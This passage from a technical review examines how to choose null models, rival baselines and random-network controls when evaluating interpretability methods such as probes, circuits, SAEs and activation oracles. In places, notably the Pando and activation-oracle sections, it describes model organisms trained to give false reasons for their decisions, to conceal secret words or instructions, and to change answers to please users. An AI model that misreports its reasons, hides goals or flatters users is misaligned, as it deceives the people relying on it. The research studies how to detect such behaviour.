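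They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the larger probe can memorise nearly any set of tags, its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shuffling the tags separately for each occurrence of a word would have reduced both probes to chance accuracy and hidden this difference.

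Because of its extra capacity, the larger probe also often mislabelled names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, apparently by combining a sign of being a name with a final "s". The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang raised the larger probe's selectivity to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy, by making its hidden layer far smaller. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not help on this task.

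Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear probe on both layers of ELMo and on a network with random weights that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The control accuracies in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Activations | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-weight network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
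| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

By accuracy, ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points better than the random network, but this small gap may understate how much the layer encodes about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors supply. The second layer's lower control accuracy shows that individual words are harder to recognise from it. A probe there has less opportunity to memorise each word's usual tag, so Hewitt and Liang infer that it relies more on grammatical information that the model derives from context.

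Selectivity also needs its own baseline, because the random network scored 20.6 rather than zero. ELMo's second layer scored 31.4, which is only 10.8 points above a network that has learned nothing about context. This baseline can also be negative. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −9.0 on the random network and −0.7 on ELMo's first layer.

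### Disputes over what selectivity measures

In 2026, Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check on a probe. They briefly define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which would describe a permutation test equally well. Soon after the measure appeared, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probes need controls but objected to this one. In real English, a tagger has to use context to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but in the control task the word always has the same tag. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which is unlike any sensible solution to the real task. The two tasks therefore differ in difficulty as well as in whether their labels are random, and part of a selectivity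 score reflects that difference in difficulty.

A second objection is that a high control score may be partly due to the language model, not just the probe. Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn random tags, since no language model could have encoded them in advance. But a model's activations do contain the identity of each word, which is most of what the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a result that also casts doubt on the assumption. Its method has no separate classifier. The language model itself produces the tag in response to a learned prompt, which leaves little room for a probe to learn the tags. Yet the method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence went against that ranking.

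*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This count includes the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. Memorising arbitrary tags for thousands of words takes many bits even if the final accuracy is high, whereas a regularity that is easy to read from the activations takes few. Voita and Titov started from one of Hewitt and Liang's least selective probes and found that the new measure did not depend on tuning the probe's settings first, which removes one choice that researchers could otherwise make in their own favour.

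These objections don't apply to the general idea of randomising one thing and keeping the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this idea in a setting where words are not the main concern. The study takes activations from different points in the written reasoning of two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trains probes to predict which ones will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position an activation came from.

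The study runs two controls for this. The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, as Hewitt and Liang gave all occurrences of a word one tag. It shows how well a probe can do from position alone. The within-position control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. This preserves the higher success rate at early positions but removes the link between activations and success within each position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. An ordinary shuffle across all positions would have been easier to beat, because it would also have removed the link between position and success.

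### Information that the model does not use

Neither shuffled labels nor a control task can show that the model uses the property a probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which certain linguistic properties did not help with the task. Probes still detected those properties in the models well above chance. These results would have been significant in a permutation test, and correctly so, because the models did contain the information.

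This matters on a testbed because the planted answer is often a claim about which information the model uses. If the builders have planted a rule that depends on one input field, a probe may also detect several other fields that the model has carried along from its input. High scores for those fields would correctly show that the activations contain them, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rule depends on them. To test whether the model uses a field, an experimenter has to change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. That experiment needs its own null model, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a network.

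### Random circuits of equal size

Claims about circuits are claims about what the model uses, and the matching null model is a random circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built random circuits by tracing random paths from the network's input to its output until they had the desired number of edges. They then compared how faithfully the proposed circuit and each random one reproduced the full model's performance. They tested whether the proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of random ones. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them.

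They tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Two come from very small models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The other two come from GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", and the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "the war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

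All four beat random circuits of their own size, and the IOI and greater-than circuits even beat random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. But a random circuit can fail because it lacks a single vital edge, however many others it has, so beating random circuits shows that a circuit contains something important, not that all of its parts belong there. Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without making either much less faithful. They call the comparison with circuits of equal size an easier, though important, version of their test.

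The test of whether every edge belongs in the circuit uses a more closely matched null model. It adds a random path to the proposed circuit, removes one of the added edges, and records how much performance changes. Repeating this many times shows how much difference it makes to remove an edge that presumably does nothing. If removing one of the circuit's own edges makes no more difference than that, the edge is superfluous. The induction and docstring circuits passed this test, but the IOI and greater-than circuits failed.

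The choice of null model decided one result. Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing a proposed circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four circuits passed when they drew the random circuits only from the parts of the model outside the proposed circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they drew them from the whole model. The first comparison is easier to pass because the random circuits cannot include any of the proposed circuit's edges.

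### Whether authors will pick an easy null model

The docstring result shows the main weakness of letting researchers choose the comparison. Someone who wanted to promote that circuit could run the easier comparison and report a significant result without saying anything false. Bennett and colleagues saw the same problem in brain imaging, where some researchers corrected for multiple tests in some comparisons but not others, depending on the results.

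A null model can be so weak that every finding beats it. Burns and colleagues point out that one obvious way to test whether a feature matters is to check whether the model's output depends on it, given all the other features. Almost every feature would pass this test in a neural network, because changing any input shifts the output by at least a tiny amount. They instead test whether the real feature has a larger effect than plausible replacements would, and add that the choice of replacements depends on the application.

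An unsuitable null model can also be impossible to beat. Méloux and colleagues list random rotations of a layer's activations among the options that need little compute. A rotation preserves all the information in the activations but mixes the individual neurons together, so it is a good test of the claim that single neurons stand for concepts. But a linear probe's weights can be rotated to match, and the probe will then score the same as before. Every null score equals the observed one and p is 1, whatever the model has learned. An author who used this control for a linear probe would therefore throw out a real finding.

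Méloux and colleagues accept that their approach does not stop anyone from setting up a test that favours a preferred explanation. They ask authors to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. This is a weaker safeguard than a fixed suite, because a reader who sees only that the docstring circuit scored better than random circuits from the rest of the model cannot tell that it would have scored worse than random circuits from the whole model. The computing time required may also push authors towards easy options. Shuffling labels takes almost none, but training 20 null models for an SAE that takes 12 hours to train would take 240 hours on the same hardware.

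Testbeds offer a better safeguard because researchers can test the null model itself on cases with known answers. Shi and colleagues ran their three strictest tests on two circuits compiled with Tracr, and both circuits passed all three. Researchers can also use a deliberately damaged method to check that a false claim is rejected. Chanin's SAE with a shuffled decoder easily outscored random weights on sae-probes, so someone who used random SAEs as the null model for the claim "this SAE has learned the right decoder directions" would have wrongly accepted it. A builder who ran that case first would know that the claim needs a different null model, a different metric, or both.

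## The case for requiring the cheapest rival method, including one that sees only the inputs

Under the third view of what a testbed should require, a method earns credit only for what tools that need fewer resources cannot do, and authors should report its score beside that of a competent rival. Unlike a null model, a rival is designed to do the task and may do it very well. The first rival to try is one with no access to the model's internals. If it can work out the planted answer from inputs and outputs, a high score on that testbed is no evidence that a method reads those internals.

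### Sorting variables by their variance

A well-documented case of a testbed that a crude rule could solve comes from causal discovery, where researchers try to work out from measurements which variables cause which. They rarely know the true answer for real data, so they test their algorithms on simulated data. They draw a random graph with arrows from causes to effects, give every arrow a random weight, and compute each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The algorithm receives only the resulting data and has to recover the arrows.

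*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that in these simulations a variable's variance tends to grow along the arrows, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise. Simulations commonly draw weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute size, so two thirds of the arrows have a weight above 1 in absolute size and amplify the variance they pass on. The paper measures this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. When varsortability is 1, sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order, and when it is 0.5, variance is no guide to the order.

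They turned the pattern into a deliberately simple algorithm called sortnregress. It sorts the variables from lowest to highest variance, then predicts each one from those before it, using a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It draws an arrow wherever a coefficient remains.

One of their examples has three variables:

A = n₁,  B = A + n₂,  C = (A + B)/√2 + n₃

The noise terms n₁, n₂ and n₃ are independent, with variances 4, 3 and 1. A therefore has variance 4, and B has 4 + 3 = 7. Substituting A + n₂ for B gives C = (2n₁ + n₂)/√2 + n₃, which has variance (4 × 4 + 3)/2 + 1 = 10.5. Sorting by variance gives A, B, C, which is the true causal order. Regressing B on A then gives a coefficient of 1, and regressing C on both gives 0.71 for each, so with enough data sortnregress recovers the whole graph. Variance rises along all four directed paths (A to B, B to C, A to C, and A to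 C through B), so varsortability is 1.

Now suppose someone records C in a unit twice as large. Its values halve, its variance falls to about 2.6, and sorting by variance puts C first. Varsortability drops to 0.25 although the causes are the same, so an algorithm that relies on variance is relying on an arbitrary choice of units.

In the standard simulations, varsortability averaged above 0.94. On graphs with 50 variables, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two more sophisticated algorithms that search for the best graph by continuous optimisation. Reisach and colleagues then rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, which reduced sortnregress to guessing the order. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable also did far worse. Much of their success had probably come from the variances too. On real measurements of protein signalling, varsortability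 was only 0.57, and the algorithms no longer performed in the consistent pattern seen in simulations.

### What standardising the data left behind

Standardising makes the three variances in the example equal, but changing the units does not change R², the share of each variable's variance that the other two predict. R² is 0.77 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.90 for C, so sorting by R² still gives the causal order. This works because noise tends to make up a smaller share of the variance further along the arrows.

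In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) found that this pattern is common in simulated data and built a second sorting algorithm that exploits it. They tested it on standardised data from 1,000 simulated networks of 20 variables. Where R² was a very good guide to the causal order, the new algorithm beat PC and matched or beat FGES, two long-established algorithms.

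The 2021 paper had already found a related clue in chains, where each variable causes only the next. Neighbouring variables tend to be more strongly correlated further down the chain. On standardised data, sorting by variance found the direction of a chain half the time, no better than guessing. Choosing the direction in which the correlations rise gave the right answer for 73% of chains with three variables and 97% of chains with ten.

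*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) offers a more thorough fix. It rescales each variable during the simulation, before computing its effects, and uses the resulting data to test whether an algorithm relies on anything besides R². It is still unclear whether real data contain the R² pattern. In the protein data, R² predicted the causal order fairly well, scoring 0.82 on the same scale as varsortability, but sorting by R² did only slightly better than a random order and worse than PC. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two real time-series datasets at opposite extremes on both measures.

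Reisach and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the R² sort as a baseline and separate datasets by how well it performs on them. Builders of interpretability testbeds could do the same with their own input-only predictors. They would also need to rerun the predictor after each fix to the testbed, since removing one shortcut can leave another.

### Which tools helped on Pando

Pando makes it harder to guess the planted answer, because every finetuned model gets a freshly sampled decision tree. Zhong and colleagues also controlled what each model reveals about its reasons. They trained 240 models to follow each answer with the true reasons for it, 240 to give only the answer, and the remaining 240 to give false reasons, taken from a second rule that shares no fields with the real one.

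For each model, GPT-5.1 reads ten of the model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then uses the rule to predict the model's decisions on the other 90 test inputs. The table gives the percentage of these predictions that were correct. The gradient tool works backwards from the yes-or-no answer to measure how sensitive it is to each field. Relevance patching (RelP) also works backwards, but uses modified rules to estimate how much each field contributed to the answer. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words the model would be most likely to output if that layer were the last. The circuit tracer maps how features inside the model lead to the answer.

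| Information beyond the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| None, but a program votes among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
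| None, but a program copies the most similar example | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

The agent with RelP beat the agent without a tool by 4.7 points on models trained to give no reasons, 6.4 on those trained to give true reasons and 3.7 on those trained to give false ones. The plain gradient added between 2.6 and 2.9 points. The other tools added almost nothing, and the circuit tracer's output lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on the models that gave true reasons. The best approach for those models was to get an explanation by starting the reply with the model's answer and "because" and letting the model continue. This raised accuracy by 8.8 points, but lowered it by 1.9 on models trained to give false reasons. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way, so only the larger gaps are clear from these averages.

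The program that copies the most similar example is about ten points worse than the agent without a tool. An even simpler program, which always gives the more common answer among the ten decisions, was right only 48% of the time on two of the three types of scenario. It falls below 50% because the test inputs appear to be evenly split between the two answers, so a "yes" majority among the ten means a "yes" minority among the other 90. The expected accuracy is then 48.7%. Beating only these two programs would show very little about a tool.

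### How good the rival has to be

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any tool can add. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(I / 2),

where I is the mutual information between the correct answer and the tool's output, given everything the agent already has. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here in natural units. If the tool reveals nothing new, I is zero and a perfect agent gains nothing from it.

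Real agents are not perfect, however, so a tool could also help by making up for an agent's poor use of its examples. The program that votes among decision trees shows that the examples could be used better. From the same ten decisions, it scored 2.1 points more than GPT-5.1 on the models that gave no reasons. On those that gave false reasons, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%. Unlike the agent, the program knew the type of rule, but a testbed could easily give the agent the same hint.

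RelP's advantage is clearer when the task is only naming the fields in the rule. Zhong and colleagues score this by F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrongly named ones. On models that gave no reasons, RelP scored 78.4, the voting program 68.0 and the agent without a tool 61.6. So RelP finds information about the rule that is hard to get from ten examples. Accuracy partly hides this, because predicting a decision also requires the right thresholds.

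RelP's lead also depends on how many example decisions the rival method gets. With three examples instead of ten, RelP led by about 10 points on the models that gave no reasons or false ones, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples rose. Someone could make a tool look good by giving the rival few examples, so a testbed should report results for several different numbers of examples.

The way builders train the models can also weaken a rival method. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of Pando's models that had learned to give only an answer. Compared with the original Gemma model, these scored 86% on a test of general conversation and 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. In one example, a released Pando model produces no explanation when asked for one. Prompting can't do well on a model that has partly lost the ability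 to explain itself, so Pando may underestimate prompting as a rival.

Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of the general ability the models had lost. They then ran nine tools under Pando's protocol. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most, and changes in the models' quality explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. Damage from finetuning may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in the table.

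### Text inversion in activation oracles

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take activations from the model under study, add them to the oracle's own activations at a row of placeholder tokens, and put a plain English question after those tokens. The question might be whether a text is favourable, or what secret goal a model is pursuing.

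An oracle can give a correct answer without having learned anything about how the model works. In about 600,000 of its roughly one million training examples, it has to produce words that came just before or after the activations, so it becomes good at recovering nearby text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. If a model writes about modular arithmetic and then changes its answer, an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may only have recovered the words. Anyone who can read the text already has that information, so the natural rival is a language model that gets the text and the same question.

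Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this comparison on two earlier methods that put activations into words. LIT trains a language model for the purpose, as activation oracles do, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training. The questions asked for facts about something named in the text, such as a country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% correctly on average, Patchscopes 38%, and the same model given only the text 64%. With Ministral-8B, LIT answered 61% correctly, Patchscopes 27%, and the model given only the text 68%. LIT did beat the text-only model on some types of question, such as athletes' sports and positions, where it was 7 to 8 points ahead with Llama.

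Li and colleagues also showed that text inversion could account for scores this high. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, then gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 64%. These questions therefore can't rule out that LIT works by reconstructing the text, though the result doesn't prove that it does.

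A second problem is that the oracle is itself a capable language model, so it can answer from what it learned in training. Jakkli and colleagues tried oracles on Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. The oracle was a finetuned version of the same Qwen model, so it had already learned the censored facts. When they ran it without any activations, its answers were as good or better, and it gave them more readily. The finetuning seems to have made the oracle less likely to avoid these topics. A run without activations takes almost no extra work, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of this work, recommends it as a standard check.

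### Where the text was not enough

In some tests the oracle did beat a language model that had only the text. Jakkli and colleagues asked both why a model had changed course in the middle of its reasoning, with four possible answers. The oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, against 47% for the language model, which saw the same few tokens. With only 15 questions, the gap amounts to three answers. The oracle also scored higher on predicting words in a chain of reasoning, with an F1 score of 0.38 against 0.30 for the next words and 0.45 against 0.20 for the previous words. These prediction tasks closely resemble the oracle's training.

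The result of a comparison can depend on how much context the method and its rival each receive. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had graders mark free-form explanations of changes of course out of 5. The original oracle scored 1.26 when given the activation of the final token alone and 2.10 when given those of the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat that of the model under study, which answered the same question after reading the full text. Restricting the oracle to one activation would have made it look weaker than it is, and giving the rival only a few tokens would do the same to the rival if a user could read the whole text.

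A cleaner approach is to train the model on answers that the text doesn't contain. Li and colleagues finetuned models on biographies of invented people, then asked LIT and Patchscopes about those people's countries, favourite foods and so on. When each person's facts fitted the associations of their name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as a model that saw only the question. After Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, LIT was right only 3% of the time, so its earlier score had come mostly from guessing countries from names. With entirely made-up countries, foods and names, both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the finetuned models had learned the facts.

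Activation oracles have had more success with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also beat the best method that used only prompts on two of three kinds of secret. For one kind, the prompt contains the secret instruction in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, so a language model that sees the prompt would be a strong rival, although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone.

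Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks on which recovering nearby text should not help, and the oracle did badly on all of them:

- Asked what number a model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, it kept repeating the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12.
- Asked whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, it reached an AUROC of 0.60 at best. A probe on the same activations got 0.77, though this is probably too high because they tested the probe on its own training data.
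- In 54 cases they gave the oracle identical tokens from two runs, one on a complete puzzle and one on a puzzle with essential information missing. It gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of them, and never correctly named what was missing.

Bauer and colleagues dispute the result on pleasing the user. The oracle often answers "no" regardless of the question, which pushes its accuracy towards chance even when it gives "yes" a higher probability in the cases where "yes" is correct. On a similar task, they measured an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This is a good reason to prefer AUROC, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC. The two teams' tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in the model, the examples, or whether they computed AUROC from the oracle's probabilities or its final answers.

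### Simple methods that use the activations

The rival can also be a simpler method that uses the model's internals. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods on two tasks, detecting a concept from a model's activations and steering the model's output towards it. The best method for detection was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that changed the model's internals. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

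The usual alternative to probing SAE latents is logistic regression on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, used the 113 classification datasets behind the sae-probes metric. The researchers looked for conditions that might favour SAEs, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and mislabelled examples. SAE probes won on some individual datasets. But when a selection procedure chose among several kinds of probe, adding SAE probes to the options brought no consistent improvement. This design is more informative than a contest between two methods because it measures what the new method adds to the existing ones.

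In MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate a variable that a model uses in its computation. SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation, which require no training. A supervised method that learns the variable's location from the effects of interventions did best. Bauer and colleagues similarly found that extra training on a set of narrow tasks never made their activation oracle outperform a simple linear probe.

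In one of two replies from SAE researchers, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that earlier comparisons chose the wrong latents, because a latent that fires on a concept may have little effect on what the model writes. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two to three times and became competitive with supervised methods. A fair comparison therefore has to use both the new method and the old one properly.

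Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are good at discovering unknown ones. The difference in means and logistic regression need labelled examples, so somebody must already know which concept to look for. Losing to these methods therefore doesn't show that SAEs are bad at discovery. But a claim that they are good at it still needs to be tested against a rival that works without labels, such as asking a language model to read the same texts and list what it notices.

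### Whether the rival won because the testbed was easy

The main objection to requiring a rival is that it can win on an easy testbed whether or not the method reads the model's internals. In Pando, when rules depended on a single field, the agent without a tool was already 94.4% accurate on models that gave no reasons, so RelP could add only 2.2 points. With two or three fields, it added about 6.5. With four, every agent scored between 56% and 61%, and RelP's lead fell to 3.6 points. Yet its lead in naming the right fields grew from 6.1 points with one field to about 23 with three or four. RelP was getting information from the models in every case, but the accuracy scores showed this clearly only with two or three fields.

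Whether the objection matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to predict a model's decisions should use the working method that needs the fewest resources, even if a more demanding one reads the internals perfectly. If the claim is that a method reads the internals, a tie with an input-only predictor doesn't settle it, and the method's builders need either a direct measurement or a harder test.

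Zhong and colleagues made such a measurement on 80 models, analysing what explained the variation in the importance scores each tool gave to different fields. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% in the plain gradient's and only 2% in the logit lens's. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation in its scores depended on which field was being scored. It was mostly detecting that the input mentioned a brand or a colour, whether or not the decision depended on it. Scores from SAE latents separated the fields in the rule from the others no better than chance.

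An easy testbed cannot explain those failures, because this measurement involves no rival. But Zhong and colleagues scored each field by adding up the SAE latents whose written descriptions mention it. If those descriptions are poor, the scores could miss information that the latents contain about the rule.

Builders can also make the test harder by removing the questions a rival can answer. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points at which a model changed course, and the oracle gave a correct and specific reason for 230. About 100 were left after they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. The text-only rival necessarily scores zero on the remaining questions, so beating it there proves nothing. Authors who filter this way should also report the rival's score on the full set and how many questions they removed.

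## Whether an untrained network is a fair lower reference point

An untrained network is a fair lower reference point only if a method should score badly on it. A network with random weights receives real inputs, produces different activations for different inputs and has the same architecture as the trained one, so a method can score well on it without making a mistake. Experiments on images, text and board games have produced conflicting results about how much of a good score can arise this way.

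### Saliency maps that ignored the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the control for methods that mark the pixels most relevant to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output to the input, and recomputed the saliency map for the same image after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

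Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when no trained weights remained, while maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. The first two methods cannot help anyone debug a model, because they would produce nearly the same map for a model with different weights.

The maps that stayed the same looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues used a network with a single convolutional layer to show how architecture alone can produce this effect. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across uniform regions and changes at edges, so edges stand out even if the weights are random.

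For some other methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Integrated gradients, which roughly multiplies the gradient by the input, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized, and its ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the decision, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

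In this test, matching maps of the same image from the trained and untrained networks show that the method does not depend on the weights. Later work on language models compares average scores instead, which can match even when the method has found quite different things in the two networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues applied the control to SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the activation, and 32 of them could fire at once. Besides the trained models, they used four variants:

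- **Re-randomised with embeddings:** Gaussian random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised without embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings.
- **Step 0:** the weights that Pythia's developers saved before training began.
- **Noise control:** the trained weights stay, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector as its embedding, so the same word never looks the same twice.

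They scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE using fuzzing, a form of automated interpretation. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the latent fires on tokens marked in a text. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

The trained models and the three kinds of random network had similar scores, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks with broadly similar accuracy. Another standard metric measures how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions, but it isn't meaningful here because a random network cannot predict text even with its original activations.

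The paper's appendix shows two randomly sampled latents for each of several layers of Pythia-6.9B. The table gives each pair's average, along with its token entropy, which measures how many different tokens the latents respond to. In the table, "random" means re-randomised without embeddings.

| Layer | AUROC, trained | AUROC, random | AUROC, noise control | Entropy, trained | Entropy, random | Entropy, noise control |
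|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Two latents are too few to judge any single layer. Over all ten, the average AUROC is 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random model and 0.51 for the noise control. The random model's average is therefore nearly four fifths of the way from the noise control's to the trained model's.

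Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and let four latents fire at once. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly less well than the full-sized ones, but their fuzzing scores were similar.

### Latents that respond to a single token

To compute token entropy, take the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is

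H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token, and log n if it fires equally on n tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the random networks. One latent at layer 16 of the random Pythia-6.9B fired almost exclusively on the word "record", with an entropy of 0.001 and an AUROC of 0.969. A description of such a latent is easy to write and apply.

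The noise control's latents had consistently high entropy, but they fired on unrelated tokens that no description could cover, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against AUROC for individual latents. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions. The trained model also had latents that were high on both measures, such as one at layer 20 that fired on parts of people's names, with an entropy of 0.639 and an AUROC of 0.900.

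The table lists ten latents per network. Three from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4 and an AUROC above 0.8, while none from the random network or the noise control do. The share of latents that pass both thresholds could be a better metric than the average AUROC, if researchers fix the thresholds before looking at the results.

### Why random weights preserve structure in text

A random embedding still gives every occurrence of a token the same vector, and the vectors for different tokens are nearly orthogonal. In Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Even the closest of 50,000 other tokens would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 on average. A latent whose encoder points along the vector for "record" can therefore fire on that word and almost nothing else. Each transformer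 layer adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it, which helps preserve the token's vector in later layers. Scores fall to chance in the noise control, which removes the link between a token and its vector.

Heap and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions,

x = Dz + noise,

where the columns of D are the directions and most of the strengths in z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

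Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The strengths are the same as before and only the directions have changed, so the result is still a sum of a few directions that an SAE could find.

Real networks also contain steps that are not matrix multiplications. One experiment tested their effect by passing two datasets through a small random network. The first was generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and the second was Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Before the random network, an SAE could represent the structured data with much sparser activations than the noise, at the same accuracy. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network had made the noise look sparse too. A random network also made real word vectors easier to represent sparsely, although that test used only one random seed.

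A random network may thus preserve sparse structure that was already in the text, in which case an SAE trained on it finds something real about language, or it may create its own, in which case the SAE finds a by-product of the architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. The noise control suggests that sparsity created by a network is not enough to produce describable latents, but it used trained weights, and random weights might behave differently.

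### What a tie between trained and random networks means

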